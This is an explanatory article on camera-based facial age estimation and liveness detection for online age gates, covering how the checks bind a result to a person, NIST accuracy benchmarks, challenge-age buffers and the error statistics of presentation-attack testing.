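# Facial age estimation and liveness checks: can an age decision be tied to the right person?

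## How does a camera-based age check work, and where can it fix on the wrong person?

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from an image of their face, without identifying them. Websites, apps and games use it to decide whether a visitor is old enough for pornography, gambling or an open chat room. It is one form of age assurance, which covers any method of establishing someone's age or age range, including checks of passports or bank records. A camera-based check normally pairs the estimate with liveness detection, which tests whether the input comes from a live person in front of the camera rather than from a picture, a screen, a mask or substituted video.

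Researchers have applied neural networks to facial age estimation since at least 2010, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, but the commercial market came with laws requiring age checks. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires providers of pornography to use age verification, age estimation or both so that children do not normally encounter it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets out this duty in *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists facial age estimation and photo-ID matching among the methods that can be "highly effective", and self-declaration, in which visitors type in a birth date, among those that cannot.

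Australia, the European Union and numerous American states have their own age-check requirements, which *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) describes. The paper also explains that typing in a date of birth no longer suffices because the service has to treat minors as adversaries who may try to get round the check. An age check is therefore a security mechanism, and an accurate estimate is not enough, because a child can still get in if the face belongs to somebody else.

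### From the camera to the gate

When a 19-year-old opens a website with an age limit of 18, the site withholds the restricted pages until she has shown her age. Otherwise, anyone could get in by declining the check. In the arrangement that Rescorla and colleagues describe as typical, the site sends her browser to an age verification provider, a separate company that judges her age. They call the party that judges age the evaluator (here, the provider) and the party that allows or blocks access the enforcer (here, the website). She may notice only that the page has changed. In a mobile app she may not notice even that, because the app takes the picture itself and forwards it.

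Her device now captures a still image or a short video. The provider can run the estimate on its own servers or on her device. Yoti, one of the largest providers, runs code in the browser to capture the face, then uploads the image to its servers.

PPC Land divides the rest of the process into four stages. A face detector locates the head in the frame. Liveness detection tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. A neural network trained on photographs of people of known age turns the pixels into a number. Finally, a rule called the "policy layer" turns that number into a decision.

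An age estimation system can output a single most likely age, the probability that the person is over a threshold, or a probability for every age in a range. An estimate usually comes with a margin, such as 25, give or take two years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public benchmark, has developers supply two functions, one that returns an age and one that decides whether the person is over a given threshold. In the first published round, five of the six developers built the second function by calling the first and comparing the age it returned with the threshold.

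Because the estimate can be off by years, services rarely set the pass mark at the legal age. They set a higher "challenge age", and anyone whose estimated age is lower must prove their age another way. *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report*, by the law firm Wiggin, compares this to the "Challenge 25" policy in shops that sell alcohol. Suppose the software estimates the 19-year-old's age as 21.4. If the challenge age is 25, she must take a second check, such as a document scan or a credit card check. She is a false negative, a person who is old enough but whom the service refuses or sends to a further check. A 17-year-old whose age the software estimated as 26 would be a false positive, an underage person accepted as old enough.

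Sources differ on how wide the buffer should be. PPC Land calls 25 the standard challenge age for a limit of 18, a buffer of seven years. Rescorla and colleagues report that the Australian government's age assurance trial described two years as typical, and that Yoti recommends three to five years for heavily regulated goods and content. With a seven-year buffer, the camera check is enough on its own only for people who look at least 25, so a typical 19-year-old would probably need the second check.

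If she passes, the provider reports the result to the website and sends her browser back there. The report is usually just a yes or no, and the website doesn't need to learn which method produced it. This is good for her privacy, but it also means the website receives a "yes" for a browser session or an account, with nothing to show whose face passed the check.

### Estimating an age and verifying one

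An age estimate is a judgement from appearance. The international standard for these systems, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines age verification as a method that calculates the difference between a verified date of birth and a later date. It also defines a third category, age inference, which uses verified facts that imply an age indirectly. ITU's *Age assurance systems* (2026), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is identical to the standard.

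Outside the standard, people use "verification" more loosely. NIST's benchmark is titled "Age Estimation & Verification", but verification there means only comparing an estimate with a threshold. Some researchers also write "face age verification" for what the standard would call estimation. When a source uses the word, it is worth checking whether the method involves a date of birth.

Documents establish age far more accurately than faces do, but many people do not have them. Rescorla and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which an estimated 9% of American adults had no valid driver's license, and in many countries young teenagers have no official photo ID at all. Almost anyone with a phone has a camera. But a face looks much the same just before and just after an eighteenth birthday, so no estimator can cleanly separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

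Both methods can check the wrong person's age, but the problem is easier to miss with a face estimate, because the face the camera captures seems to belong to the person being checked. It is well known that an identity document can belong to someone else, and the ISO/IEC standard requires a system that relies on one to ensure that the document is genuine, current, unrevoked and "associated with the right individual".

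### Three links between a face and a user

ISO/IEC defines binding as the property that relates an age assurance result "to the correct individual". A doorman who checks a face can see that the same person walks into the bar. An early working draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), describes binding as straightforward when the check happens on the spot, but "not obvious" when it happens remotely.

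A doorman can see that the person he checks is the person he lets in, but an online service has to establish this through three separate links. The face in the image must belong to a live person who is present (presence), that person must be the one asking for access (request), and the same person must be the one who uses the access later (later use).

Liveness detection checks that a real person is present at the camera. It faces two broad classes of attack: presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photo, a replayed video or a mask, and injection attacks, in which someone feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's own. Testing what was in front of the lens is of limited use against injection, so the provider also needs some reason to trust the device and the app that send the images. Rescorla and colleagues find that establishing that trust is practical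 on phones that run only approved software and much harder on desktop computers, whose owners can install what they like. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that some services had left out liveness detection or a challenge age.

No part of an ordinary estimation check tests the request link. Suppose a 14-year-old starts the check and a 41-year-old man sits down in front of the camera. Liveness detection correctly passes him, because under the ISO/IEC definition it determines only whether a sample comes from "a living subject present at the point of capture". The software then estimates his age as 40, which is within a year. Every component has worked correctly, but the website receives a "yes" and opens the 14-year-old's session.

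Rescorla and colleagues call this adult assistance, and they have parents and older friends in mind more than strangers. The 2023 draft used the term collusion for one version of it, in which one person obtains an age result and hands it to another. The draft stated that the second person should not be able to use the result, but left each system to explain how it would prevent this. Rescorla and colleagues think prevention would require a biometric check of the user at each step, adding friction and intrusion each time.

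If a service doesn't store the result when a user passes the age check, the user has to repeat the check on the next visit. This already happens to people who browse in private mode or delete their cookies. Each repeat costs the service a fee and tries the user's patience, so services have a reason to store the result in a cookie, in the app or in an account. Anyone who has the phone or the password can then use the stored result.

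A service can choose to add components that help keep an age result tied to the right person. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *Unpacking Age Assurance* (2026) follows Miles, a 16-year-old who unlocks a game's 16+ features. The system stores his result as an age token, a reusable digital credential, and ties it to a passkey on his device. When he lends the phone to James, who is 15, the token can't be used until someone enters a PIN or pattern or passes the phone's biometric check. This works against a casual borrower, but less well against a friend who knows the PIN, because the PIN doesn't show who entered it. Some designs therefore tie the credential to the holder's body. *Biometric Bound Credentials for Age Verification* (2025) proposes a credential that opens only when its rightful holder is physically present, with a liveness test each time.

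A credential locked to a face is tied to whichever face was present at the first check, so if the wrong person passed, strong protection of later use preserves the mistake. The lock may still defeat the purpose of the substitution, because the helper would have to come back for every visit. That is probably its main value against an adult helping a minor pass.

### Why any adult face will do

An age check is a different task from face recognition, although both begin with a camera and recognition often has its own liveness test. NIST keeps them in separate programmes. A slide in *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists "How old? Old enough?" under face analysis and "Same person or not?" under recognition. The technical reason, given in a footnote to NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Age Estimation*, is that recognition software compares two photos and its developers train different networks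 towards different goals.

When a phone unlocks for its owner's face, the software compares the new image with one the owner enrolled earlier, so an impostor has to resemble that particular person. An age estimator works from a single image, with no enrolled face to compare it with, so any adult who looks old enough can pass a check set at 18.

In *Vulnerability of Face Age Verification to Replay Attacks*, Korshunov, George and colleagues conclude that age checks are easier to attack than face recognition, because the image presented only has to show a face of the right apparent age. It does not have to preserve anyone's identity or depict a specific person. They also doubt that existing defences will work as well for age checks, because developers have trained biometric attack detectors on datasets with almost no children, the people an age check is supposed to catch.

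When face recognition rejects an impostor, the mismatch serves as a warning. The ISO/IEC standard calls such a warning a contra indicator, meaning information that casts doubt on an age result or on its binding to the right person. A substitution at an age gate produces no mismatch, because the face isn't compared with another. The check goes through as usual unless liveness detection or some other part of the service raises a doubt.

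The main reason not to enrol a face is that doing so would remove what makes age estimation attractive. The method does not require a provider to keep the image, and vendors commonly promise to delete it at once. Britain's data protection regulator has accepted that estimation used purely to sort people by age does not involve the specially protected kind of biometric data, since it does not single anyone out. PPC Land, which reports that decision, also describes a 2026 position paper that tested 14 age estimation models on three face-matching benchmarks and found that their internal representations of faces fell orders of magnitude short of what identification would need. If that holds up, a service cannot use its age estimation software to check that a returning user is the same person as last time. It would have to add a recognition system and store something for it to compare.

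A document check with a selfie match restores a reference face, the photo on the card. Rescorla and colleagues reason that because the card is hard to tamper with, the evaluator can trust that its photo and birth date are the ones the issuer put there. If the photo matches the person at the camera, the card is theirs, and so is the birth date. A borrowed card then works only for someone who looks like its owner. Without the selfie, there is little to stop anyone from using another person's card.

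This reduces the user's privacy, because the provider learns their name and exact date of birth, often their home address, and also gets a current photograph. In 2025 a breach exposed information that users of the chat service Discord had handed over for age checks. Estimation also carries a privacy risk, since a provider that holds a face image could run it through a face search engine, but it does not start by asking for the user's name.

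The selfie match compares the person at the camera with the card, but it compares neither of them with the person who wants to use the website. The man of 41 can still match his own genuine passport and open the 14-year-old's session. The request link becomes stronger only where the service already has some information about its user, for instance where it requires a name for the account and rejects a card in a different one. Many services that need an age check have no such name and, for the sake of their users, probably should not collect one.

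### Six ways to reach a wrong decision

Substitution means that the software checks a face that does not belong to the person who will use the service. Most of the failures below are substitutions.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Link that breaks | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or video of an adult | The camera captures an image of a face, not a face | Presence | Liveness detection |
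| Replaced camera feed | False images reach the software in place of the camera's own | Presence | Liveness detection, plus checks on the device and app |
| Live adult standing in | A real adult takes the check for someone else | Request | Nothing in an ordinary estimation check |
| Child made to look older | The right face, with a misleading appearance | None, if the face is the child's own | The estimator, and sometimes liveness detection |
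| Result passed on afterwards | Someone else uses a session, account or token that has passed | Later use | Device lock, passkey or a repeated check |
| Plain estimation error | The software misjudges an honest user | None | Challenge age and a second check |

The case of a child made to look older is hard to classify. If only the child's own appearance is changed, binding holds but the age is wrong. If the child wears a mask, or software alters the images before they reach the provider, presence fails as well. The line between these cases is blurry, and a provider that sees only the resulting image may be unable to tell them apart.

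Plain estimation error is the only failure in the table that involves no deception, and it is the one that accuracy benchmarks measure. NIST runs the algorithms on roughly eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, none of them taken to get past an age gate. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in one of the benchmark's periodic updates, the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 0.017, or about 17 in every 1,000 underage subjects. That rate measures how often the software mistakes a young face for an older one. It excludes cases where an adult takes the check for a child, such as a 41-year-old man who takes it for his 14-year-old nephew. A wider buffer wouldn't prevent this, because the uncle would clear a challenge age of 30 as well as 25. The provider's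 own statistics would count the check as a correct judgment of an adult.

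## How accurate is the estimate when the right person is in front of the camera?

When users take the check themselves, the result depends on the estimate, which is often wrong by two or three years. The harm from these errors depends on the service's pass mark and its users' ages.

### How the software learns an age

Age estimation networks typically assess skin texture, face shape and facial proportions, according to Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, who spoke at a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*. Training takes hundreds of thousands of images, possibly more, and privacy concerns make pictures of children especially hard to collect.

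There are three common ways to set up the training. In regression, the network outputs a single number, and training reduces the gap between that number and the true age. In classification, each year of age is a separate class, and the network gives each class a probability. Plain classification ignores the order of the ages, so for a girl of 17, an answer of 18 counts as just as wrong as an answer of 60. The third method corrects this by training the network to give 17 the highest probability and nearby ages, such as 16 and 18, smaller ones. The system can then report the average age, weighted by these probabilities, as its estimate.

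A system that gives a spread of probabilities across ages can also add up the probabilities for ages under 18 and base its decision on the total. Christopher Gaul, a research scientist at the developer Cognitec, argued at the workshop that this total matters more for catching underage users than the estimated age does. He reported that Cognitec's dedicated over-18 detector wrongly flags fewer adults as underage than its age estimator does. NIST found no such advantage in its first round, but that was a weak test because most developers had simply compared their age estimate with the threshold. Under the rules Hanaoka presented in 2025, developers should submit a separate yes-or-no function only if it is more sophisticated than that comparison.

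Whichever method a developer picks, estimates tend to drift towards the middle of the training ages. Gaul described how the software usually overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of old people. This happens because a face is only rough evidence of age. If a face could belong to a 16-year-old or a 24-year-old, and the training set has many more 24-year-olds, a guess closer to 24 keeps the average error low.

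A simple model gives an idea of the size of the drift. Suppose the training ages follow a bell curve with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 12 years. Suppose also that the age a face suggests differs from the true age by random noise with a standard deviation of 4 years. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

estimate = 35 + k × (apparent age − 35), where k = 12² / (12² + 4²) = 0.9

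A 16-year-old who looks 16 gets an estimate of 17.9, and a 60-year-old who looks 60 gets 57.5. If the picture is poor and the noise grows to 6 years, k falls to 0.8 and the estimate for the 16-year-old rises to 19.8. A service therefore does better to ask for a new picture than to estimate from a bad one. Developers can reduce the drift by training on more faces near the legal age, but many of those faces are children's, and pictures of children are hard to get.

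### What NIST measures

NIST's benchmark uses four large sets of photographs. Hanaoka gives the size of each, and NIST's *daon_001*, a results page for one algorithm, describes how officials took the pictures.

| Image set | Images | People | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | US consulates in Mexico; small images, some of them photographs of prints |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | US police, after arrest; most often 480 by 640 pixels |
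| Application | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | US immigration offices; plain background, no glasses |
| Border | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | An officer's webcam; heads often turned, lighting often poor |

A much smaller set consists of 1,991 self-portraits by one artist, Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost every day since 2000.

The best-known measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between the estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. NIST also reports false positive and false negative rates for people of each age at different pass marks. It separately counts images for which the software produces no estimate.

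When NIST first tested age estimators, in 2014, the best one came within five years of the true age 67% of the time. NIST calculated that a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 with that algorithm. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) reported the first round of the current benchmark in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. It covered six commercial algorithms, none of which was best throughout. On the visa photographs from the 2014 test, the best mean absolute error (MAE) had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. For people aged 18 to 24, the error ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the algorithm and the image set.

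Hanaoka and colleagues warn that MAE is the wrong measure for an age check because it does not count large overestimates, the errors that let a minor in. Among the six algorithms they tested, Neurotechnology's had a lower MAE than Yoti's on application photographs of people aged 18 to 24 (3.7 years compared with 4.1), so a buyer who looked only at MAE would choose Neurotechnology. But at a challenge age of 25, Neurotechnology's algorithm passed 35% of the 17-year-olds, while Yoti's passed 11%.

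### From an average error to a pass rate

Converting an MAE into a pass rate requires an assumption about how the errors are spread. The simplest is that estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true age. The MAE is then √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so an MAE of 3 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.76 years.

A 16-year-old passes a mark of 18 if the estimate is at least 2 years too high. Two years is 0.53 standard deviations, so if errors are normally distributed, about 30% of 16-year-olds pass without a buffer. At a challenge age of 25, the estimate has to be at least 9 years too high, or 2.39 standard deviations, and the share falls to about 0.8%.

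This protection makes it harder for young adults to pass. With the threshold set at 25, a 20-year-old passes only if the software overestimates her age by 5 years or more, which happens about 9% of the time. The service sends the other 91% of 20-year-olds to a further check, along with half of 25-year-olds.

The same calculation can start from the error rate a service will accept. To let through only 1% of 17-year-olds, the service must set the mark at 25.7, which is 2.33 standard deviations above 17. With an MAE of 2 years instead of 3, a mark of 22.8 would be enough. Each one-year reduction in the MAE lowers the mark needed by almost three years. If services lower their marks as the software improves, most of the benefit goes to people in their early twenties.

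Most real algorithms do worse than this. In the August 2025 update of their report, Hanaoka and colleagues list pass rates for 33 algorithms on the application photographs, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The table below compares the worked example with the algorithms that have the lowest, median and highest pass rates for 17-year-olds.

| Share estimated at 25 or over, by true age | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
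|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (normal errors, MAE of 3) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Idemia's second algorithm (lowest) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Ondato's second algorithm (median) | 1.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm (highest) | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Idemia's algorithm comes close to the worked example, but its MAE on these photographs was 2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24, lower than the example's 3. With normal errors, an MAE of 2.6 would let only about 0.7% of 17-year-olds past a challenge age of 25. The comparison is rough, since the age groups differ and some of NIST's 17-year-olds were presumably almost 18. Still, real errors include more big misses than a normal distribution predicts, and the gap is wider at a challenge age of 28. There the worked example passes 0.17% of 17-year-olds, while Idemia's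 algorithm passed 0.7%, about four times as many.

The drift towards the middle also contradicts the assumption that errors centre on the true age. If estimates for 16-year-olds centre on 17.9, as in the training example, and the spread stays the same, 49% of them pass a mark of 18 and 3% pass a mark of 25.

Errors are correlated across pictures of the same person. All six first-round algorithms overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every self-portrait, by around five years, and Hanaoka and colleagues could not explain why. A 16-year-old whose age was overestimated in the same way would pass an age threshold of 18 most of the time, whatever the average for her age group. Kalina's estimates also jumped by a year and a half or more from one day to the next, which matters if a service allows repeated tries. Error rates also differ by sex and region of birth, so an overall average describes few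 people exactly.

A service can compensate by raising the challenge age, and Hanaoka and colleagues measured the effect of doing so. They averaged the false positive rates of 13- to 17-year-olds, giving less weight to the younger ones because they are less likely to try. For Yoti's first-round algorithm, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut this average from 0.029 to 0.003, but increased the share of adults sent to a further check from 8% to 20%. Those percentages give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and younger adults would be sent to a further check far more often. At a challenge age of 25, the same algorithm would have sent 67% of 20-year-olds to one.

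### What the lowest error rate covers

The rate of 0.017 that Biometric Update reported from NIST's May 2026 update belongs to a Dermalog algorithm and has a margin of plus or minus 0.010. It comes from the "application" category, photographs taken in immigration offices. The article gives no ages, but the rate almost certainly covers only 17-year-olds, because the outlet's other articles on the test point to that age. *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* gave first-round headline rates of 0.047 for Incode and 0.353 for Neurotechnology, and Hanaoka and colleagues list the same rates for age 17. The rate of 0.024 for Idemia in *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* also matches the age-17 column. *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* describes the test as one of people close to 17.

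So Dermalog's rate is for 17-year-olds in well-lit office portraits, with equal weight for each of twelve groups (two sexes and six regions of birth). The rate should be much lower for younger children, since Idemia's algorithm passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds but only 0.1% of 14-year-olds. It is probably higher for worse pictures, since the lowest rate in the first round was 4.7% on the application photographs and 13.0% on the border photographs.

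The lowest rate on this measure fell quickly at first, from 0.047 in May 2024 to 0.024 later that year, and then more slowly, to 0.019 by August 2025 and 0.017 in May 2026. The last drop is far smaller than the margin of error, so it may not be a real improvement.

Accuracy may still improve. Patrick Grother, who presented NIST's work at the biometrics workshop, sees potential in combining the best systems, which gave better results than any of them alone. Another approach gives the software an earlier photograph of the same person, taken at a known age. Hanaoka reports that this cut the MAE of one Idemia algorithm from 3.02 years to 1.99. However, someone would have to keep a dated photograph of the user, and NIST now asks developers who submit such a function to describe a real use for it.

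NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026, according to PPC Land. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the ranking of algorithms changes with the weight given to each age, the people tested, the image resolution and the threshold. In an earlier update, covered in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, Yoti had the lowest MAE for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25. A website for adults and a chat service for teenagers could therefore sensibly buy different software based on the same benchmark.

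### Are the test photographs enough like selfies?

An online age check usually gets its picture from a phone or laptop that the user is holding, while most of NIST's photographs are official portraits that someone else took. Grother accepted at the workshop that this difference can count as a limitation, but replied that age estimation should not rely on a particular type of image or photographic conditions.

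That is a fair demand to make of developers, but a website can't use it to predict its error rate, because the accuracy of current algorithms depends on the type of image. In the August 2025 update, Hanaoka and colleagues report that Yoti's most recent algorithm had an MAE of 2.4 years on mugshots, 3.3 on application photographs and 4.3 on border photographs, all for people aged 18 to 24. Another algorithm had an MAE of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 on visa photographs. Some algorithms vary much less. One of Idemia's had an MAE between 2.1 and 2.8 years on all four sets.

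Yoti says one of the sets, the mugshots, does resemble selfies. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, the company's chief executive, Robin Tombs, says the mugshots are the best approximation to pictures from mobile phones. NIST now breaks down its mugshot results by the number of pixels between the pupils. At 120 to 199 pixels, a newer Yoti algorithm had an MAE of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30. Yoti also argues that, because its software is more accurate on larger images, a service can reach the same false positive rate with a lower challenge age.

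The point about resolution is reasonable, since the pupils in the border photographs are only 38 pixels apart on average and a modern phone does far better. But the MAE of 1.71 comes from one group of adults, with no minors, and an average error doesn't show how many 17-year-olds would pass. Police photographers also control the pose and lighting, unlike a teenager in a bedroom.

Phone selfies probably fall between the mugshots and the border photographs in quality, because they have the resolution of mugshots but some of the bad lighting and turned heads of border photographs. Yoti's August 2025 algorithm would then have an MAE between 2.4 and 4.3 years for young adults, which is too wide a range for setting a challenge age. NIST's tests also leave out interactive sessions, in which a user can try again with a better picture. An app that asks the user to move closer or find more light should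 get better results than the same software does on a single archived photograph.

Better test images would narrow the range. In April 2025 Hanaoka expected a new set of high-resolution images, covering ages 14 to 99, within months, and a global set that would include younger children.

### Why limits of 13 and 16 are harder

A seven-year buffer above 18 works because most adults are well over 25. At lower age limits, the buffer includes the people the service is for. A social network with a minimum age of 13 and a challenge age of 20 would send almost every teenager to a further check.

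The software makes smaller errors on children than on adults, but they are still too large to solve this problem. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error (MAE) of about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. For ages 13 to 16, first-round MAEs ranged from about 2.5 to 5.2 years. By October 2024, a Yoti algorithm had the lowest MAE for that age group, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

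Suppose that errors are again normal and unbiased, with an MAE of 1.88 years and therefore a standard deviation of about 2.36. With the pass mark at 13, about 34% of 12-year-olds pass. Raising the mark to 15 cuts that to 10%, but 80% of 13-year-olds and half of 15-year-olds then fail. Similarly, with an age limit of 16 and a pass mark of 18, 10% of 15-year-olds would pass and 80% of 16-year-olds would fail, if errors are the same size at those ages.

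An adult who fails the camera check can usually prove their age with a credit card or a driver's license instead. A 13-year-old has neither, so a failed estimate can leave her with no way to prove she is old enough. This puts pressure on the service to keep the buffer narrow, which lets in more 12-year-olds.

Some services also need an upper age limit, for example to keep adults out of a chat room for teenagers. In NIST's child online safety test, an algorithm should accept only people aged 13 to 16. Yoti's October 2024 algorithm accepted 57% of them, the highest true positive rate at the time. It also accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12. Bynn Intelligence (2026) announced in July that its algorithm now had the highest true positive rate.

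Ofcom is more pessimistic about accuracy at younger ages than NIST's figures for children might suggest. PPC Land reports the regulator's position that current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, and that facial estimation is less accurate at younger ages. The disagreement may come partly from the data, since NIST's comparison of children with adults used only visa photographs from Mexico. It is probably also about what counts as accurate, because a two-year error is small compared with the seven-year buffer at an adult website but as large as the gap between 14 and 16.

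## How does liveness detection work, and what do its tests show?

Age estimation software gives an age for any face it receives, including a 40-year-old's face in a magazine. The estimate is useful only if liveness detection, which the standards call presentation attack detection (PAD), first rules out such pictures. Most published tests of liveness detection cover identity checks, such as those for opening a bank account, where the concern is that someone will use another person's picture.

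### What the software looks for

Some systems are passive, meaning they judge only the picture or video and don't ask the user to do anything. Paper and glass reflect light differently from skin, and a camera pointed at a screen often picks up traces of the screen's pixel grid. In a video, a living person blinks and shifts slightly, and as the head turns, the nose moves across the frame more than the ears do. The system uses these cues to check that the camera is looking at a face rather than a reproduction of one.

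Other systems give the user a task, such as turning their head, smiling or saying random words. If the app selects the task during the check, a correct response is evidence that a person is present and reacting to it.

Light from the screen can do a similar job with no effort from the user. The phone shows a random series of colours, and the software looks for the same series in the light reflected from the face. A match is evidence that the picture was taken during the check and that the light fell on something with the shape and surface of a face. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey chapter, describes prompted actions and changing screen colours as extra evidence for online checks, where users will cooperate to some extent but an attacker works in private and can try repeatedly.

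Vendors call a liveness check "active" if it gives the user a task. Schuckers (2025), a biometrics researcher, notes that the ISO/IEC standards do not define the word. The standards distinguish voluntary responses, such as smiling on request, from involuntary ones, such as the reflection of coloured light or a change in pupil size.

Some phones also have sensors that measure depth, for example by timing how long light takes to return from the face. The resulting depth map can show whether the object in front of the camera is shaped like a head. An ordinary webcam supplies only a flat colour picture, so a website can't count on having a depth map.

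Checks on the device examine where the images came from rather than what they show, to establish that the software is analysing what the camera captured. The provider may test whether its app is unmodified, whether the phone's operating system is intact and whether the images come from a physical camera. In the strongest version, called attestation, secure hardware signs a statement that these conditions are met.

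### Two error rates and one threshold

A liveness system usually scores how suspicious the input looks and rejects anything above a threshold. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects.

Suppose a laboratory makes 200 attacks on a system and has 1,000 genuine users try it. The system scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Most attacks score high and most genuine users score low, but the two groups' scores overlap.

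| Reject scores above | Attacks accepted | APCER | Genuine users rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 of 200 | 1% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| 50 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| 70 | 36 of 200 | 18% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |

The software is the same in all three rows. Its vendor could truthfully advertise an APCER of 1% or a BPCER of 1%, so neither figure means much without the other.

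The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) give automated border gates as a case for keeping BPCER low, because attacks are rare there and false alarms take up staff time. For access to bank accounts, they would keep APCER low because fraud is expensive. The choice is less clear for age checks. A website may lose a visitor each time the system rejects a genuine user, but a child who gets in costs it nothing unless a regulator finds out, so the website has a commercial incentive to set a lenient threshold.

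This pressure is stronger because attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 checks are attacks, a system set to the middle threshold in the table stops 95 of them but also rejects 396 genuine users. Genuine users, who are the ones who complain, therefore make up about four in five rejections.

An average APCER can also hide a serious weakness. If a system stops all 900 photographs but only 50 of 100 masks, it misses 5% of attacks overall but 50% of the masks. Testers therefore report the rate for each type of attack separately.

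The term "false positive" can also cause confusion. iBeta, an American testing laboratory, uses it for a genuine user whom the system flags as an attack, whereas in age estimation it means an underage person accepted as old enough.

### The testing standard and iBeta's levels

APCER and BPCER come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness detection. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to run tests and report the results, and it classifies known types of attack. It does not prescribe detection techniques or assess the security of a whole system, and it covers only attacks at the capture device, which in an age check is the camera.

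This standard has no levels, though vendors sometimes advertise a "level" of compliance with it. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a glossary entry from an identity company, calls this the most repeated mistake in the industry. The levels come from iBeta's testing programme, which ranks attacks by the time, skill, equipment and money needed to prepare them. iBeta is accredited by NIST's programme for testing laboratories.

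Level 1 covers simple attacks, such as printed photos, pictures on a phone screen and paper masks. Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a vendor's guide, puts the limits at about eight hours of preparation and $30 per attack. To pass, a system must stop every attack and reject no more than 15% of genuine users. A typical test has about 900 attempts, roughly 150 for each of six types of attack. Level 2 allows more elaborate attacks. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* describes Level 3, which iBeta added in 2025 for sophisticated, targeted attacks.

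The 15% allowance makes a pass easier to get than the perfect score suggests. The example system above, with its threshold at 30, would reject 12% of genuine users, which is within the limit but more than most websites would accept. If a customer later moved the threshold to 70 to keep its visitors, the product would still have its certificate, but the laboratory would never have tested it at that setting. Some products don't need the allowance. Innovatrics' *Level 1 iBeta presentation attack detection conformance* reports that the company's passive system stopped all 1,500 attacks and accepted every genuine login.

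### What no failures in 150 attempts supports

A perfect score does not mean that the true error rate is zero. Suppose a system accepts a share p of all attacks of one type. The chance that it stops 150 of them in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 150 times. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

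A system with no failures in 150 attempts could still let through about 2% of attacks of the kind tested. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and works for any large test with no failures.

The next table turns the question round and gives the chance that a system with a known error rate gets a clean result.

| True share of attacks accepted | Chance of no failures in 150 attempts | Chance of no failures in 900 attempts |
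|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 1% |
| 1% | 22% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 5% | Practically zero |

A system that accepts one attack in 200 would therefore come through 150 attempts clean almost half the time.

With 900 attempts, the upper limit falls to 0.33%, and with the 1,500 that Innovatrics reports, it falls to 0.2%. But these limits apply to the average over all the attacks in the test. If there are six types of attack with 150 attempts each, the true rate could be 2% for one type and zero for the other five, and the average would still be 0.33%. Only 150 of the attempts provide evidence about any single type.

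Even the 2% limit assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers learn less from holding the same mask up to the same phone ten times than from trying ten different masks on ten phones, so repeated attempts make the real limit higher. How much higher depends on how many different objects, people and devices the laboratory used, which can't be determined from the number of attempts alone.

A test result applies only to the types of attack that the laboratory tried, however many attempts it made. A clean Level 1 result gives no error rate for silicone masks or injected video. It also doesn't show whether the system would stop a live adult from taking the check on a child's behalf.

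### Tests that publish the failures

A product that misses a single attack fails Level 1, so every Level 1 certificate records a perfect score. Public tests that report results for all participants give a better idea of how well liveness detection generally works.

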